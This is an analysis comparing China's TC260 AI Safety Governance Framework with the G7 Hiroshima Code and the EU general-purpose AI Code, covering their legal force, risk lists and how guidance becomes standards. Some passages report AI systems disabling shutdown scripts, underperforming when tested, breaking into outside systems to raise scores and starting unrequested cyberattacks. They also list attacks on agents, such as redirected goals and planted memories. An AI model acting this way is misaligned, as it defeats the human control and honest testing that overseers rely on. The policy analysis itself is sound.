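# China's AI Safety Governance Framework compared with the G7 Hiroshima Code and the EU general-purpose AI code

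## The documents compared and how far each one binds

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document on the risks of artificial intelligence and what developers, companies and regulators can do about them. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 1.0 in September 2024, 2.0 in September 2025 and the current 3.0 in September 2026. Two other documents cover much of the same ground. The G7 countries published the International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems (the Hiroshima Code) in October 2023, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) followed in July 2025. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products, like the models behind well-known chatbots.

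All three documents are voluntary, but the legal consequences of not following them differ. A company that doesn't sign the EU Code must still comply with the EU AI Act. The Hiroshima Code has no corresponding law. A company that disregards the Chinese framework may have to follow parts of it a year later as a binding standard.

### TC260 and the regulator above it

TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, is formally part of China's standards system. The Standardization Administration of China formed it, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). In practice, it works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet,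 data and AI, and places TC260 among the organisations beneath it. The CAC therefore supervises the drafting of the guidance and also writes and enforces binding AI rules.

Some of the companies that the framework addresses helped draft it. China's computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, released version 2.0 jointly with TC260. Sheehan and Singer found that that version's acknowledgements list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names a state research academy for cyberspace and the CAC's data and technology centre, along with research institutes and industry firms.

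TC260 presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme that President Xi Jinping had launched in October 2023, and to build consensus among governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and individuals. In *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, the lawyer Liza Mark (2024) described the same version as non-binding guidance for AI developers, service providers and users.

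Whether the framework mainly addresses foreigners or Chinese officials matters for its legal weight, since a diplomatic text predicts little about domestic rules. Sheehan and Singer weigh both readings of version 2.0. The official English translation and the calls for international cooperation suggest a foreign audience. But version 2.0 was released during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, even though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese technical standards. They conclude that the main audience is domestic. That still seems the better reading for version 3.0, which was released at the same annual event, this time in Jinan, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reported. However, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also addresses foreign readers by naming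 the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed, as a platform for aligning countries' rules and technical standards.

A company that ignores the framework breaks no rule by doing so. What it risks is indirect, and it can come by two routes.

The better documented way for the framework to become binding is through technical standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put that version into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in force within the next nine months. Version 2.0 contained a scheme for grading risks, and ten days after its release TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the US National Institute of Standards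 and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also guidance without legal force, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding requirements much faster.

The other route is informal. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, described it in a television interview included in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that Version 3.0 is not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a standard when they supervise companies, and that a company that meets it also earns credit with its customers. This is plausible because the same agency guides the drafting and supervises the companies. However, this is one academic's account, and Wen gave no example of a regulator using the framework this way.

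### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese title of the framework contains the word anquan (安全), which means both safety and security. TC260's own English version says "safety", while Xinhua's English report on the release of version 1.0 called it a "security governance" framework, as did Mark. Neither translation is wrong, but in English "AI safety" suggests accidents, dangerous capabilities and loss of human control, while "AI security" suggests hackers and stolen data. Sheehan and Singer point out that anquan can also extend to "content security", which in Chinese usage includes keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's output.

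The range is easy to see in TC260's text of version 3.0. Under the single heading of AI anquan risks come:

- a model that invents facts;
- a thief who copies a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work;
- a model that refuses an instruction to shut down;
- an attacker who tricks a model into producing illegal information;
- foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips.

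A European regulator would recognise each of these as a problem, but would not use one word for them all, and would probably regard the last as trade policy. Even the opening statement of principles uses anquan in two senses within one sentence. It begins with a "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" view of anquan, a stock phrase of Chinese foreign policy in which the word is normally translated as "security". It then refers to preventing AI anquan risks, where TC260's English version uses "safety".

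Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, but the EU Code covers them in separate commitments. Its "safety mitigations" keep a model's risks acceptable, while its "security mitigations" protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. Anyone comparing a Chinese provision with a European one first has to decide whether it resembles the safety commitment, the security commitment or neither.

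Much of a Chinese "safety assessment" may concern forbidden political content, so a foreign reader could be wrong to infer that a service that passed one was tested for help with biological weapons. It would also be a mistake to read every use of anquan as a euphemism for censorship. Version 2.0 already dealt with weapons of mass destruction and with loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and these passages mean roughly what a Western safety researcher would take them to mean.

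### The Hiroshima Code and its reports

Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of talks on how to govern the newest AI systems. One product of the talks was the Code, published on 30 October 2023 (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). On 1 December, the G7's digital and technology ministers endorsed a wider package that included the Code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes the package as the first of its kind that the leaders of the G7 democracies had agreed on.

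The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers of the most advanced systems, whether companies, universities, charities or public bodies, to take eleven actions. Developers should test for risks and reduce them before and during release, watch for vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. They should also share information about incidents with each other and with governments, publish their risk-management policies, secure their models against theft, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The remaining four concern research on risks, work on global problems such as climate and health, international technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

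The Hiroshima Code uses advisory language throughout, setting out what organisations "should" do or "are encouraged" to do. Even where it calls systems that undermine democratic values or facilitate terrorism unacceptable, it says only that organisations should not develop them. It uses "must" for states, in reference to duties they already have under human rights law. The G7 governments said they took this approach because they wanted developers to act while governments worked out more lasting and detailed rules. They left each jurisdiction free to put the actions into effect in its own way, and the EU, which takes part in the G7, later did so by statute.

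In the same text, the governments promised to develop monitoring tools with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire that developers fill in about their own practices, opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form for small firms and separate questions for model developers, application builders and deployers (OECD, 2026).

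OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each participating organisation to answer every question, declare that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and repeat the process at least once a year. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Before publication, its staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD also states that a place on its public list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

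As a limited sanction, the OECD can remove an organisation from the list if it stops reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with what it reported. But the OECD doesn't verify the substance of reports, so the last two grounds depend on a journalist, researcher or employee exposing the discrepancy. The sanction doesn't affect companies that never joined.

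This kind of self-reporting still has some value. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published answers, and annual reports make it easier to notice when a company quietly retreats from an earlier promise. But as evidence that a safeguard exists and works, a report is only about as reliable as the company's word.

### The EU Code and the law behind it

The EU Code exists because of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 56 of the Act requires the European Commission's AI Office to encourage codes of practice that explain how to meet the Act's duties, "taking into account international approaches" (Springlex, *Article 56 Codes of practice*, 2024). Independent experts prepared the Code (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose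 AI Code of Practice* (2025), nearly 1,000 interested parties took part, including model developers, academics, civil society groups and representatives of member states, and the Code was published on 10 July 2025, after missing its May deadline.

The EU code has three chapters and twelve commitments, set out in the Future of Life Institute's unofficial copy, the *Code of Practice Explorer*. The transparency and copyright chapters contain one commitment each and apply to providers of general-purpose models generally, though the transparency chapter exempts some open-source models. The other ten commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

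Each chapter corresponds to duties in the Act. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. However, none of the Code's twelve commitments covers the public summary of training content, so a provider that follows the whole Code must still produce that summary separately.

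These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so they can cover a Chinese laboratory.

What does a provider gain by following the Code? Less than a guarantee. Article 55(2), which Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* gives in full, offers three ways to show that one has met the duties on systemic risk:

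| Route | What the provider does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Follows the commitments and documents how | May rely on this to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard appears |
| Harmonised standard | Meets a European standard adopted at the Commission's request | Gains a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Own method | Chooses other adequate means | Must demonstrate them to the Commission, which assesses them |

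The first two rows differ in the burden of proof. Under a presumption of conformity, the authorities assume that the provider has complied, and anyone who disagrees has to show otherwise. The Code creates no such presumption. A signatory can give the AI Office its evaluations and reports as evidence that it did what Article 55 requires, but the Office can still find that they fall short. The Code's objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In practice, a signatory can still expect an easier process with the regulator than a company that uses its own method, because the Commission has already examined the Code. It issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

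Under the original Act, the Commission could have approved the Code by a formal implementing act and given it "a general validity within the Union", in the words of ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The new Article 56(6), in the copy that the Future of Life Institute hosts, requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the duties and to publish its assessment, but no longer mentions approval. The amendments gave companies more time on high-risk AI systems but deferred nothing that already applied to general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

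### Between guidance and law

The Hiroshima Code is the closest of the three to pure guidance. No authority can act against a company for departing from it. At most, the company can lose its place on a list it joined voluntarily.

The EU Code is at the other end of the scale, although the Code itself is not binding. A provider that refuses it must still comply with the duties on general-purpose models, but must prove compliance in another way. The Commission has had full powers to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains, and the powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories.

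The TC260 framework falls between the G7 and EU codes, but how far it binds varies from passage to passage. What TC260 has written about labelling AI-generated content has largely become rules. Its passages on loss of control have no comparable force and may never gain it, because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI regulation so far, with other concerns secondary. A risk's inclusion in the framework is good evidence that Chinese experts and officials take it seriously, but whether a company must act on it depends on the standards or regulations that followed.

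Chinese laboratories have also written rules for themselves. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, allows the fullest comparison with Western practice. This Shanghai framework is voluntary and has no legal force. It sets out a procedure for severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

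## How the Chinese framework is built and what each version changed

All three versions of TC260's framework follow roughly the same order: principles, a classification of risks, technical countermeasures, broader governance measures, and practical guidelines for the people who develop, deploy and use AI. In its announcement of version 3.0, carried by Xinhua, TC260 said it had kept the framework's core logic of classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively.

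### The working order

The principles set priorities more than duties. In both 1.0 and 3.0, TC260 puts AI innovation first, then asks for tolerance of experiments, quick adjustment as risks change, a combination of technical and managerial measures, and international cooperation. Version 1.0 had four principles, and 3.0 has a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, which says that AI should always remain under human control. Version 1.0 called for prompt action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and 3.0 also includes threats to human survival and development.

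The next part of the text classifies the risks. In 3.0, TC260 derives three classes from three descriptions of AI:

- As a technical product, AI has flaws in its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. These are the inherent risks, such as a model that invents facts or an attacker who corrupts training data.
- As a tool, AI can do harm when people use it carelessly or maliciously. These are the application risks.
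- As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, AI can disrupt social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. These are the derivative risks.

The classes overlap. Version 3.0 treats a model that deceives its testers as an inherent risk, an AI system that launches a cyberattack nobody asked for as an application risk, and AI that escapes human control as a derivative risk. A Western safety researcher would probably treat all of these as one problem at different stages, so the Chinese position on loss of control is spread across all three classes.

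Sheehan and Singer regard the pairing of risks with technical countermeasures as the core of the framework. The pairing is loose, at least in version 1.0, where TC260 listed 26 risks, six of them in models and algorithms. It gave only two countermeasures for those six: to keep making AI easier to explain and predict, and to follow secure development standards that remove flaws and bias. Other pairs match more closely. For example, TC260 addressed the risk that foreign export controls cut off chips and software by telling developers to consider the security of their supply chain.

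Governance measures cover what a single developer can't do. For version 2.0, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists laws, ethical reviews, ways to trace AI-generated content, evaluation systems and shared databases of risks. For 3.0, China Central Television's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment, while companies build safety requirements into every step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, of the state research academy that helped draft the framework, told the broadcaster that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

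The guidelines come last. In 1.0, TC260 addressed them to four groups: model developers, service providers, users in key areas and the general public. Since 2.0 it has arranged them by life-cycle stage, from research and development through deployment and operation to use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, says the new arrangement leaves fewer gaps and fits the way companies build products. The arrangement also makes it a little harder for a company to identify its own duties, because one company may develop, deploy and run a model.

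### Weapons knowledge as an example

In version 1.0, TC260 classed the risk that AI helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction as an application risk, under the misuse of "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. It was concerned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

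One countermeasure is for developers to select training data strictly and leave out sensitive material on these weapons. TC260 put this under inherent data risks, although it classes the danger itself as an application risk. Once a service is running, providers should remove functions that people might abuse and keep the service within a preset scope. They should also get better at tracing how people end up using the system, to prevent uses such as weapons manufacture.

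Version 2.0 describes the danger more fully. According to Sheehan and Singer, it describes a loss of control over weapons knowledge and says that extremists and terrorists might obtain that knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation. In this technique, a system searches outside documents and gives what it finds to the model to use in its answer. TC260 again proposed leaving sensitive material out of the training data, but that doesn't affect documents the system looks up later. Version 1.0's limits on services and tracing of end use are better suited to the retrieval risk TC260 identified.

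The later parts of the framework support these countermeasures but are not specific to weapons. Sheehan and Singer highlight version 2.0's call for an AI safety assessment system, which could in principle test whether a model still gives dangerous answers. They add that the science of such measurement is immature in China and elsewhere. Geopolitechs mentions that the life-cycle guidelines include logging during operation, and a provider could hardly trace weapons-related use without logs.

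The clause on training data gives developers a goal but doesn't define sensitive material or specify how to check that none is left. A technical standard would have to do both.

### Version 2.0: social effects and extreme risks

Version 1.0 already had countermeasures and guidelines, but 2.0 was much more detailed. Geopolitechs counted over 30 measures in the 2.0 guidelines, including a way to return to an earlier version of a model during development and checks for vulnerabilities in outside tools before deployment. Commentators described the change as one of type, which undersells 1.0. Geopolitechs called 1.0 a declaration and 2.0 an instruction manual, and Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, saw a move from a static list of risks to a method for the whole life cycle.

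| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three, with separate entries for agents and robots |
| Risk grading | The concept only | Five levels, based on three factors | Grading principles in an appendix |
| Guidelines arranged by | Type of reader | Stage of the life cycle | Stage of the life cycle |
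| Appendices | None | Include principles for trustworthy AI | Risk grading, AI agents, trustworthy AI |

Version 2.0 added the derivative class. TC260's text of 1.0 has only two classes, although Geopolitechs describes it as already having this one, and it places disruption of the social order among the "ethical risks" of applications. In 1.0, TC260 said little about employment except that AI would change traditional views of it. In 2.0, as Sheehan and Singer report, TC260 said plainly that AI reduces the value of labour and causes a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. It also said that dependence on AI tools could weaken people's ability to learn, do research and create independently. SESEC also lists pressure on energy and other resources among the derivative risks.

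Sheehan and Singer judge that version 2.0 gave open-source models their first authoritative treatment in a Chinese government document. In version 1.0, TC260 had already noted that flaws in a foundation model pass to the products that other developers build on it. In 2.0 it applied this point to models that anyone can download and alter, and added that these models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The only countermeasure it proposed was stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

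Version 1.0 had already covered extreme risks, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* mentioned frontier risks in its headline on that version. Version 2.0 covered them in more detail and gave them greater prominence. An appendix of principles for trustworthy AI listed human control first and said that people should keep the final authority over decisions. For extreme situations, TC260 proposed circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when something goes wrong, and "one-click" controls that let a person stop it. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a Chinese-language expert explainer of 2.0, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important updates.

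### Version 3.0: agents, robots and self-improving AI

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 attributes the update to AI's shift over the previous year from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An AI agent plans a task and carries it out through other software, for example by sending messages, running programs or changing files, so its mistakes have direct effects. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law, said in the China Central Television interview that China Daily excerpted that version 3.0 pays closer attention to agents because what they do in virtual space now affects the physical world.

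TC260 gives agents their own group of application risks, which follows the way an agent works:

| Part of the agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals its credentials, or it has more access than the task needs |
| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the request, or an attacker redirects it to another goal |
| Use of tools | An attacker takes over a tool or corrupts the answers it returns |
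| Memory | It keeps data that it should have deleted, or an attacker plants false memories |

The framework has a separate group for risks from embodied AI, its term for robots and other machines that AI controls. TC260 lists faulty sensors, physical injury, emotional dependence on human-like machines, and failures that spread through a fleet, where one faulty vehicle or warehouse robot could set off accidents across the whole network. Another group covers cyberattacks, including those that people carry out with AI and those that an agent begins on its own while pursuing a legitimate task.

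The longest appendix of 3.0 is a risk-management framework for agents. It takes up about nine of the 48 pages of the Chinese text, more than the chapter on technical countermeasures. TC260 evidently thinks agents need their own procedure.

Across its three versions, the framework has moved from treating loss of control as speculation towards treating it as an engineering problem. In 1.0, TC260 put it at the end of the list of risks, as a future possibility that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. In 3.0, related behaviour appears near the front, among the existing faults of models. A text box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately performed worse once they noticed a test, and models that broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to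 industry reports and doesn't name the models or their developers, so the box shows what Chinese regulators take seriously but isn't a new finding. TC260 concludes that if models behave this way, people may be unable to interrupt them, and safety tests may give false results.

The preface also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and each improvement makes the next one easier. TC260 writes that AI has already shown such a self-accelerating trend, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. The English summary of Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports this more weakly, as a warning that AI "may" show such a trend, while the Chinese text presents the trend as fact. In the principles, TC260 also calls for work on shared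 norms for catastrophic AI risks.

The framework still gives priority to development. In the same principles, TC260 recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under supervision and within limits that keep the risk manageable. The stated purpose is to give companies room to make mistakes with new technology and correct them. Geopolitechs lists no sandbox among the governance measures in 2.0, while 3.0 has a section on one. In the television interview, Wen described the aim as a moving balance, with stricter safety measures where innovation turns out to be riskier.

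### How the text becomes a standard

According to Geopolitechs, the CAC has been slow to issue new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and uses the yearly framework to maintain its influence. Technical standards are therefore the main way the framework's advice reaches companies. TC260 drafted the plan for these standards, the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), in January 2025.

Labelling has moved from a proposed countermeasure to standards in force. In 1.0, TC260 identified the risk that people can't tell whether they are dealing with AI or where content came from, and proposed labelling AI output clearly. The labelling standards that Sheehan and Singer mention took effect in 2025, but that doesn't prove the framework caused them. The CAC had its own reasons to want labels, since controlling online content is central to its work.

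TC260 sometimes appears to prepare the framework and its technical follow-up together. On 22 September 2025, a week after releasing version 2.0, it issued practice guidelines on AI emergencies, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes as a scheme for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. The committee could hardly have drafted them in a week, so at least part of the framework probably describes work already under way. This makes the framework more useful for predicting rules than a statement of hopes would be.

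Risk grading is at an earlier stage. That month, TC260 opened drafting of a standard titled "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application", according to SESEC. The standard's effect will also depend on other ministries, because 2.0 calls for sector regulators to adapt the grading scheme to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme still rather high-level and bureaucratic.

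Industry can also start the process. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told China Central Television that trade bodies could bring AI users and security companies together to write group standards, which might later become industry or national standards. A company that helps write a group standard gains some influence over rules it may later have to follow.

### The dispute over the audience

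Sheehan and Singer judged version 2.0 to be mainly for Chinese readers. They based this partly on China's decision not to present the framework at the United Nations a week after its release. China instead launched a separate AI+ International Cooperation Initiative there, a vague appeal to other countries to spread AI through their economies as China is doing. They see the framework as an example for other countries to follow rather than groundwork for any particular agreement.

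Version 1.0 referred in general terms to open platforms and dialogue, but version 2.0, as Geopolitechs notes, names the United Nations, the G20 and the BRICS group as places to develop global rules. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, introduced 2.0 to English readers under the headline "AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management" (Lin, 2025).

The timing of version 3.0 seems to strengthen this case. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, and ten days later, at the White House, President Xi called for AI safeguards, as The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The headline's phrase closely matches the fifth principle of 3.0. The title of Concordia AI's briefing on 3.0 also refers to what the framework revealed before Xi met President Trump.

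But the date is weak evidence, because TC260 released the earlier versions on 9 September 2024 and 15 September 2025, also during the annual cybersecurity week. Version 3.0 would probably have come out in mid-September without a summit. The similar wording shows that Xi and the committee shared a position, as one would expect of a head of state and a state body.

The contents are better evidence, and most of them point to a domestic audience. For example, a list of ways an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory is useful to a Chinese company building agents but of little use to a diplomat. Geopolitechs also expects the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to represent China abroad while the CAC keeps to its domestic system.

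An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, makes it less likely that the framework's passages on extreme risk are there just for foreigners. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and which threatens human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. A Party theory journal would be an odd place for such a warning if it were meant only for foreign governments. The article didn't call for slower development, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

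The preface and principles of 3.0 probably serve both audiences. The more technical material is a better guide to what Chinese companies will have to do, especially where TC260 has already begun to draft a standard.

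## Which risks the documents share and which only one side lists

The Chinese framework, the Hiroshima Code and the EU Code all list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and some form of losing control over AI as risks. They differ most in the political and trade risks they list. The lists have different purposes, so the same risk can matter more in one document than in another.

A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU Code commits to always assess four "specified" systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also commits to look for others, guided by the Code's five types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and by examples such as major accidents and discrimination. The company has to work out whether each example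 applies to its model. The specified risks fit well with the safety policies that leading developers had already written. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy from an organisation that tests AI models, draws mainly on the EU chapter but also on those developers' policies.

The Hiroshima Code's list of risks has seven entries and is part of its first action, on finding and reducing risks. Organisations consider them "as appropriate" when they design their tests. TC260's list is much longer, partly because the framework covers every kind of AI and includes harm to AI systems as well as harm from them. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0.

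In the table, a version number shows which text of the Chinese framework an entry comes from.

| Risk | EU Code, safety and security chapter | Hiroshima Code, first action | TC260 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Specified risk: enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | CBRN risks, such as lower barriers for non-state actors | 1.0, application risk: non-experts able to make and use weapons. 2.0: loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities |
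| Cyberattack | Specified risk: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Offensive cyber capabilities | 3.0, application risk (2.2.3): spread of attack capability, lagging defences, attacks begun by agents |
| Loss of control | Specified risk: people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Models that copy themselves or train other models | 3.0, inherent risk (2.1.1): behaviour that departs from expectations. Also a derivative risk: AI that escapes human control |
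| Manipulation | Specified risk: strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs | Disinformation, under threats to democratic values | 1.0, application risk: "cognitive" risks. 3.0, application risk (2.2.2): emotional dependence and manipulation |
| Physical harm and chain reactions | Major accidents, as an example | Control of physical systems; chain reactions that affect a whole city | 3.0, application risk (2.2.2): injuries by robots, failures that spread through a fleet |
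| Bias | Discrimination, as an example | Harmful bias and discrimination | 3.0, inherent risk (2.1.2): bias in design, training and data |
| Privacy | Personal data, as an example | Violations of privacy and data protection law | 3.0, inherent risk (2.1.3): unlawful collection, leaks, false personal information |
| Employment | Not named | Not named | 2.0, derivative risk: falling demand for labour |
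| Democracy and rights | Fundamental rights, as a type of risk | Threats to democratic values and human rights | 1.0: no entry on democracy |
| Information content | Illegal, hateful or false content, as an example | Disinformation only | 1.0, application risk: includes threats to "ideological security". 3.0, inherent risk (2.1.1, 2.1.3): illegal output |
| Supply cut-offs | Not named | Not named | 3.0, inherent risk (2.1.4): other countries' export controls |

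Other EU rules may cover risks that are missing or minor in the EU column, since the chapter covers only large-scale harm from the most capable models. EU data protection law covers privacy more generally, and other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination by, for example, software that ranks job applicants. TC260 covers all of these risks in one document.

### Weapons of mass destruction

The EU Code covers the risk that a model enables attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. A model can do this by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could cause. It can help at any stage, from designing a weapon to obtaining and releasing materials. The Hiroshima Code mentions only the lowering of barriers.

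All three documents address the risk from people who want such a weapon but lack the skill to make one. The Hiroshima Code refers to non-state actors. TC260 wrote about non-experts in version 1.0 and, as Sheehan and Singer report, about extremist groups and terrorists in 2.0. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report on misuse of AI by non-state actors, also covers terrorist organisations and international criminal groups. It grew out of talks in Munich in February 2026 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. Governments can discuss terrorists more easily than each other's weapons programmes, which may be one reason the category is so widely shared.

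The documents differ on attackers who are already experts. Suppose a model helps a trained virologist make a pathogen spread more easily. The EU definition covers this case because the possible harm has grown, even though the model hasn't lowered a barrier to entry for the virologist. Version 1.0 of China's framework focuses on non-experts, so it doesn't clearly cover the case. Version 2.0 probably does, because it refers to weapons knowledge and capabilities in general.

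Version 2.0 also covers more kinds of help, because it treats the spread of the knowledge itself as the danger. According to China Daily, the reasoning is that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge related to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. On this view, a model that can reproduce the relevant chemistry is already a concern, even if the same facts are in a library. Under the EU definition, the model must make a significant difference to what an attacker can do.

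This affects which tests are useful. A written exam on weapons science gives a fair idea of the risk version 2.0 describes. To assess the risk in the EU code, a developer also needs to estimate how much further an attacker would get with the model than without it. An exam result from a Chinese assessment could therefore be only part of a European one.

A smaller difference is in the weapons covered. The Chinese entries include missiles, which the G7 and EU lists leave out. Only the G7 and EU lists include radiological weapons, such as a conventional bomb that scatters radioactive material.

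Chinese policy documents differ in how much attention they give to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, China's official arms control white paper warned about AI combined with dual-use chemicals but not about other AI-related CBRN risks or cyber misuse. By September 2026, the headline of another Concordia AI briefing reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks involving AI and biology.

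### Cyberattacks

The EU Code defines the risk of cyber offence as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model might enable these by finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code that exploits them or letting one attacker run many operations at once. The Hiroshima Code sets no minimum scale, and adds that the same abilities can be used for defence and might be appropriate to include in a system.

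Version 3.0 of TC260's framework divides the subject into three entries. The first, on the spread of attack capability, is close to the European definition. An attacker can now carry out a complex attack by giving orders in ordinary language, or even build autonomous cyberweapons and pass them on.

The second entry concerns defenders and has no counterpart in the G7 or EU lists. TC260 warns that protection based on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail against automated attacks that adapt, and that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. TC260 names no countries here, but the day before version 3.0 was released, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article saying that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, as reported in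 AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A Chinese developer can't reduce that danger by testing its own model. The entry is partly about national defence, whereas the EU Code concentrates on what a provider's own model makes possible.

The third entry covers agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 explains in a text box that this could happen when developers let an agent use networks, run programs and handle files, but the limits on its behaviour, its isolation from other systems and the live monitoring are all too weak. Faulty reasoning can then lead directly to real actions. TC260 adds that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, escaped test environments and connected to outside networks.

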